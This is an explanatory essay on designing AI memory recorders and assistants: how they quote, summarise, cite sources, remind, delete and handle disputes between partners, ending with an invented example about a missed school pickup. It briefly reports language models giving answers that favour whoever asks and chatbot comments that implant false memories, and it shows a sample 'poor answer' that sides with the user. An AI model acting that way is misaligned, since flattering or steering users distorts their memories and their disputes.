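AI recorders mostly show owners their past as sentences written by software, so the wording and timing of those sentences could matter as much as what a device records. Researchers have tested several designs on small groups, but they mostly measured whether people liked a design, found it quick or felt more confident, and rarely whether people remembered events correctly.

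### Five prototypes

MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* describes a headset that transcribes its wearer's conversations and plays short answers through the bones of the skull, leaving the ears free. The wearer presses a button and asks a question, or stops mid-sentence and lets the software fill in what is missing. A shopper who trails off after eggs and bread hears "Bananas". In a 2024 study, 20 people used Memoro during live conversations. Its answers were 85 per cent shorter than those of a standard language model. Participants found the task less demanding, their conversations didn't suffer, and they became more confident about what they recalled. But they would probably have become more confident after hearing a wrong answer too.

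Ten people aged 60 to 86 later wore a second version for ten days. They recorded over 140 hours of speech and used the memory functions more than 460 times, or four or five times each per day. Some used the device to prepare for sensitive conversations. MIT Media Lab concludes that constant recording seemed integral to the wearers instead of intrusive because it was often useful. The people they were preparing to talk to may have felt differently.

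Ren and Lu (2025), in *Gaze Archive*, tested smart glasses that save whatever the wearer is looking at when they double-tap a ring. Sixteen people saved details from pictures on a screen while listening to a recording, using the glasses for half the pictures and a phone for the rest. Saving took 2.4 seconds with the glasses and 7.6 with the phone, and all 16 preferred the glasses. The software's answers about the saved pictures were 66 per cent accurate with the glasses and 73 per cent with the phone, a gap that could be due to chance. Ren and Lu call this "recall accuracy", but they did not test what the wearers remembered.

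*Memento* (Kim, Yang and Kaufman, 2026) tested reminders that arrive unasked. Its augmented-reality headset software stores each question along with the place, time, activity and object in view. When similar circumstances recur, it shows an up-to-date answer beside the object, such as the weather by the front door. Nine people used it for two to four days, and it brought back 135 of the 196 questions it had stored. They liked having one less step. But the software mistook a square grocery bag for luggage and showed the user travel times, and another person "sometimes wanted more control". Because Memento brings back people's interests rather than events from their lives, the study is evidence about the timing of reminders, not about memory.

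*MemoryDiorama* (Ihara, Shiino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that got people to say much more about their past. It turns five photographs of an event into a moving miniature, seen through a headset, and adds people, weather, light and water that the photographs may not show. Eighteen people each described three events from their own lives using photographs, one with the photographs alone, one with a still 3D map added, and one with the generated scene added.

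| Average per person | Photographs only | With a still map | With a generated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the event itself | 29.6 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sights, sounds and other sensations among those details | 4.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| General knowledge, repetition and asides | 11.6 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| Descriptions of the pictures or scene | 2.7 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Visual detail of the memory, rated out of 7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

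Ihara and colleagues did not assess accuracy or false memories, so nobody knows how many of the extra details were true. One participant recalled that it had been cold by the ocean, which could be a memory that the moving waves revived or a guess based on them. Participants expressed about as much doubt about their memories with the generated scene as with the photographs. In a separate technical test, the software gave about a quarter of the generated elements a wrong position or path, or none at all. Errors like these could enter people's memories without making them less confident in what they remember.

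Only one of the five prototypes is mainly about evidence. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone and web app that extracts tasks, names, appointments and similar details from conversations. The app stores the original passage beside each summary and shows the source and time with every answer. When it finds no support for an answer, it reports that the memory is not available. Ten people with memory difficulties tried it in scripted scenes and found short answers much easier to use than long ones.

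The developers have not yet measured how often REMORA finds the right passage or correctly refuses to answer. They have built a suitable test of 250 questions, 70 of which have no answer in the conversations. Every recorder on sale needs such a test, because a search will return its closest matches even for a conversation that never took place.

### Asking the owner to remember first

An assistant should tell people where their keys are, but it should let them try to recall things they will need to remember later without help. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered more, 81 per cent against 75, but after a week they remembered 42 per cent and the others 56 per cent. Getting an instant answer from an assistant is like rereading. Trying first also keeps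 a person's memory separate from the record, which helped the police officers who wrote their reports before watching footage.

Many users would dislike having to recall an event before seeing the record. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Guessing can also harm people with severe memory loss. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson found in 1994 that people with amnesia learned words better when they were kept from guessing wrongly, probably because they could not later tell their guesses from the answers.

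A sensible default is for the assistant to answer practical questions at once, and to ask what the owner remembers before answering only when the answer may be used in an argument or the owner has chosen to practise remembering. Direct tests support each part of this rule, but none used an AI recorder.

### Giving a cue or a full account

Software can also respond with a hint. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MemoCue*, trained language models to answer "Where are my keys?" with a question such as whether the person did anything unusual after coming home. Nine raters compared the wording of hints from several models and preferred MemoCue's to GPT-4's 83 per cent of the time. The raters were not trying to remember anything, so the result shows that the hints sound helpful but does not show whether they aid recall.

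Better evidence comes from a five-month study of Pensieve, a 2010 system that emailed people prompts for reminiscing. Tejaswi Peesapati, Dan Cosley and colleagues studied 91 users. Shorter, more general prompts drew more replies. So did people's own photographs, but those replies tended to list facts about the picture instead of telling a story. This fits Sellen and Whittaker's argument that a cue and a complete record serve different purposes.

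A full account leaves its reader little to retrieve, and reviewing part of an event can make the rest harder to remember, as it did for the Essex students. For reminiscence, an assistant could instead show a cue, such as one picture or one sentence in someone's own words, and wait for the owner to ask for more. A cue is useless if the memory is gone, though, as most of CG's were. The suggestion to start with a cue is an inference from these studies, and researchers could easily test it by giving the same people cues in some weeks and full summaries in others.

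### Quoting, summarising and inventing

The evidence for keeping the original is much firmer. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated year, the systems that stored the actual words answered the most questions correctly. Ren and Lu found the same with pictures. Working only from written descriptions of what people had looked at, their software scored at most 46 per cent on 50 hand-picked photographs. When it kept images as well, its best score in their tests was over 84 per cent. A stronger model than the small open one they used would write better descriptions, but no description can cover everything someone may ask later. The images took up roughly a hundred times more storage.

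An assistant can keep the whole passage and still give a short answer. Memoro's software can shorten a sentence about a woman's name and job to "Emily, Software", which is ideal for someone who has forgotten both at a party. Shortening Anna's offer in the same way would leave only "Friday". An assistant can give names, places and dates without the surrounding words, but when it reports what someone said they would do, it needs to include the conditions. This is an inference from how summaries go wrong, as no experiment has compared short answers with full passages in a dispute.

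Generated scenes are different because they add things that nobody recorded. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person, for between one month and two years. Users chose what to feed the chatbot, and one left out whatever might shame the family. Over time, users dwelt less on the dead person's faults, and AI-generated conversations began to blur with their own memories.

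These are users' own reports, and no one tested their memories. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues found more memory errors in people who had seen AI-altered pictures. Together, the two studies are reason enough to keep generated scenes out of answers about what happened. People could still have the scenes for pleasure, with a label that stays on the picture. Banning them would be a real loss, since they drew out 29 per cent more details about events than photographs did, and some of those details were presumably true.

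### Showing where an answer comes from

A source is most useful for catching errors that read as good English, and transcription produces many of these. Jawaid and colleagues tested a speech recogniser on recordings of people reading aloud. It got 5.7 per cent of words wrong in clean recordings and 10 per cent after the researchers added a light echo, like that of an ordinary room. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than gaps. At the higher rate, a 14-word sentence would contain 1.4 errors on average, and nothing in the text would show where they were.

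The developers therefore see the stored passage as the main defence, since a user who doubts an answer can read its source. This works well against a bad summary but less well against a misheard "can't", because the passage is itself a transcript and would contain the same mistake. Only the audio could settle what was said, and Bee and Apple delete it.

Attaching only a link to each answer may do harm. Yifan Ding and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they had checked the citations. A link that nobody opens therefore raises people's trust in an answer they haven't checked. The assistant should show the supporting passage next to the answer, without requiring a tap. REMORA's developers similarly argued that evidence three taps away is in practice no evidence.

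Wording can also convey doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

Specific warnings worked in the word-list experiments, so an assistant should probably name the weak point in its record, such as an uncertain speaker label or an hour when the recorder was off. Nobody has compared specific warnings with the general one Apple puts on every summary. No company is known to have measured the error rates needed to give a percentage, though a percentage would look more scientific.

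### Reminders that nobody asked for

In December 2014 Facebook's Year in Review feature showed the web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year aged six. Drawings of people dancing surrounded the picture. Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". The software had treated a picture that drew many responses as a happy one.

Unrequested reminders can sometimes be appropriate. Pensieve's users valued its spontaneous prompts. In trials that Ellen Isaacs, Steve Whittaker and colleagues published in 2013, 44 people recorded everyday experiences in an app and looked back on them over a month, and their well-being improved on several measures. Unlike Meyer, however, these participants had written the entries themselves and knew they would see them again.

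Software cannot yet reliably identify which kind of memory it has found. Kim and colleagues measured how well their software recognised scenes and activities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 normally, but 0.57 and 0.30 on blurred or dark images. They used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are better, but a photograph may show no sign of what happened to the person in it.

Jawaid and colleagues designed REMORA to stay silent by default. It offers a reminder only if the conversation shows a clear need, its search finds something, and it can avoid repeating what someone has just said or reading out a memory about another person. The last condition matters for any device with a loudspeaker, because a guest might hear the reminder.

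An assistant can reasonably remind people of appointments and promised errands without being asked. Before it shows photographs of people or accounts of quarrels, it should ask which people and periods the user wants to see, and treat no reply as a no. Li and Lan found that some bereaved people want more contact with the past, and one compared her chatbot to a crutch. Others will miss pictures they would have loved. This rule is an inference, based on a judgement that an unwelcome reminder hurts more than a missed one.

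### Keeping, fading and deleting

Anderson and Schooler's forgetting curve suggested that a machine should rank old material low instead of deleting it. Dorri and Zwick describe a benefit of deletion that the curve leaves out. When two people forget at about the same rate, neither can bring up every old episode in an argument, and both can count on small offences fading. Dorri and Zwick call this mutual forgetting, and it ends when one partner owns a recorder. They predict that people will feel less watched if they can see what a system has kept and can set an expiry date, but nobody has tested this.

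One compromise is for the assistant to stop showing items in reminders and summaries after some months but keep them searchable. This works for a receipt or the name of a restaurant. It does little for Anna, because Tom will search the record when they are quarrelling. The assistant should therefore delete conversations recorded at home after a period that both people choose.

Deletion also has to be complete. An early version of REMORA kept its data in three separate databases, so a memory could still be retrieved if its deletion failed in one of them. The developers moved everything into a single database, where removing a record also removes its summary, its search entries and any links to it from answers. They made the change partly because 46 of the 50 people they surveyed had at least slight worries about privacy. However, 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked about an assistant that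 listened with consent.

Thorough deletion makes cheating easier, since Tom could remove the one passage that supports Anna. A note that something from that evening is missing, without its contents, would limit his advantage. REMORA treats corrections similarly, storing the new version alongside the original. That way, no one would mistake a recollection Tom typed in for something the device had heard.

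### When two people disagree

In an ordinary quarrel, each person should be able to ask the assistant about conversations they took part in, but not about the other's phone calls in the next room. Dorri and Zwick list equal access to records among their remedies for memory power asymmetry. This principle follows from their theory, but no one has tried it with couples.

Both partners should also see the same passage, with the surrounding conversation and any later exchange on the subject. Otherwise the person who asks first frames the question, and language models tend to give answers that favor whoever is asking. Developers could check for this by asking the same question as each partner and comparing the answers. If "Did Anna promise?" and "Did I promise?" produce different accounts of one conversation, the product isn't ready for use in disputes.

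The assistant should quote what people said and let them explain their own motives. Even married couples guess each other's thoughts poorly, and there is no good evidence that software does better from a transcript. Its guesses also tend to persist, as they did with ASIDE. It would be better to ask Anna what she meant and store her reply with her name and the date.

The assistant also shouldn't rule on who was in the wrong, though many users will ask it to. A recording can help people agree on the facts, but blame also depends on values that a transcript doesn't contain, as the Georgia police chase showed.

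### When one partner denies what happened

An assistant that declines to assign blame should still state the facts. Suppose a man tells his wife he never threatened to lock her out, but her transcript contains the words "If you go out tonight, you're not getting back in." If she asks whether he said it, the assistant should say yes and give the sentence, the date and the time. A gentle reply about how people remember things differently would support his denial.

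Scoboria's group found that people in her position often waver already, so a vague answer could lead her to give up a true memory. Dates matter too, because the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in close relationships, created in England and Wales in 2015, requires the behaviour to be repeated or continuous. A record covering many months can show such a pattern even when no single evening does.

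If every answer ends with a stock warning that transcripts may contain mistakes, anyone who denies what they said can point to it. This is another reason to warn only about passages with a specific weakness.

Her safety also conflicts with equal access. A rule that lets both partners open the same passages would reveal to a violent man that his wife has been recording him. Yet the controlling partner may be the one who owns the recorder, and software can't distinguish the two cases. It can still answer questions about what was said by giving the same quotation to whoever asks. Sharing is harder, and the safest rule is probably that two people must switch sharing on together and the software never announces a recording to someone who hasn't joined. This leaves Anna exposed if Tom records alone, which is a serious drawback but a smaller one than the danger to the wife.

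No study supports this choice directly, so people who work with victims should test any such design before a company releases it.

### Who was collecting Leo?

In this invented example, Maya and Ben have a six-year-old son, Leo. On Thursday 12 November nobody collects him from school, and a teacher waits with him until five. That evening Maya, who wears a recorder, asks her assistant, "Didn't Ben promise to collect Leo today?"

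The transcripts contain two relevant passages. On Tuesday evening Ben said, "I can get Leo on Thursday, as long as the meeting doesn't run over." On Wednesday morning he said, "They've moved it to four, so Thursday's tricky," and Maya answered, "Okay, let's see."

A poor answer would be:

> "Yes. On Tuesday, Ben promised to collect Leo today. He doesn't seem to have taken it seriously, and it's understandable that you feel let down."

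A better assistant first invites Maya to write down what she remembers Ben saying. It then answers:

> "He offered to if his meeting ended on time, but later said it would be tricky. On Tuesday at 7.42 p.m. he said, 'I can get Leo on Thursday, as long as the meeting doesn't run over.' On Wednesday at 8.15 a.m. he said, 'They've moved it to four, so Thursday's tricky,' and you answered, 'Okay, let's see.' I'm not sure that's everything, because the recorder was off from 8.30 that morning until six this evening. Ben can open the same passages. I can't tell you whether it counted as a promise."

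Ben's access depends on the assumption that the couple turned on sharing together. The table explains each difference and how far the evidence applies to the situation in Maya's kitchen.

| What the better answer does | Finding behind it | Direct test or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for Maya's memory first | Officers wrote better reports when they wrote before watching | Direct for police reports, inference for couples |
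| Opens with one short sentence | Jawaid and colleagues' ten users found short answers easier | Direct, but a small pilot that measured ease of use |
| Keeps the condition and quotes the words | Systems that stored the original words answered most accurately | Direct for the software's accuracy, inference for quarrels |
| Includes Wednesday as well as Tuesday | A search can miss a later change of plan that uses different words | Inference |
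| Begins a doubt with "I'm not sure" | Such phrases led people to accept fewer wrong medical answers | Direct for medical questions, inference for memories |
| Names the hours when the recorder was off | People got better at spotting a false word after a specific warning | Inference |
| Leaves out Ben's attitude | A chatbot's comments on people's answers increased false memories of a robbery | Direct for a video of strangers, inference here |
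| Doesn't take Maya's side | People were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an agreeable chatbot | Direct for intentions, not for what people later did |
| Lets Ben see the same passages | Dorri and Zwick's case for equal access | Inference from theory |
| Leaves the promise to the couple | Viewers of one video agreed more on the danger than on whether it justified the police's actions | Inference |

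The better answer is more than three times as long, and Maya is tired and angry. She may stop after the first sentence, so it has to be accurate on its own. People who were upset did better with SpeakSoftly's plainer version, which is a reason to leave out the sympathy as well.

If Ben had said "I'll get Leo on Thursday, don't worry" and nothing later had changed the plan, the assistant should have begun its answer with "yes." If Maya had asked at half past three, with Leo still at the school gate, it should have skipped the transcripts and suggested that she ring Ben or the school.

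Researchers could test the two answers as whole designs. They would record consenting couples making small arrangements over a month and keep the audio themselves. When a couple disagreed about an arrangement, software would give them one style of answer or the other at random. A week later, each partner would separately write down what the other had said and how the disagreement had ended. The researchers would compare these accounts with the audio to see which style left people with more accurate memories, and with each other to see whether either style had brought the couple closer to agreement.
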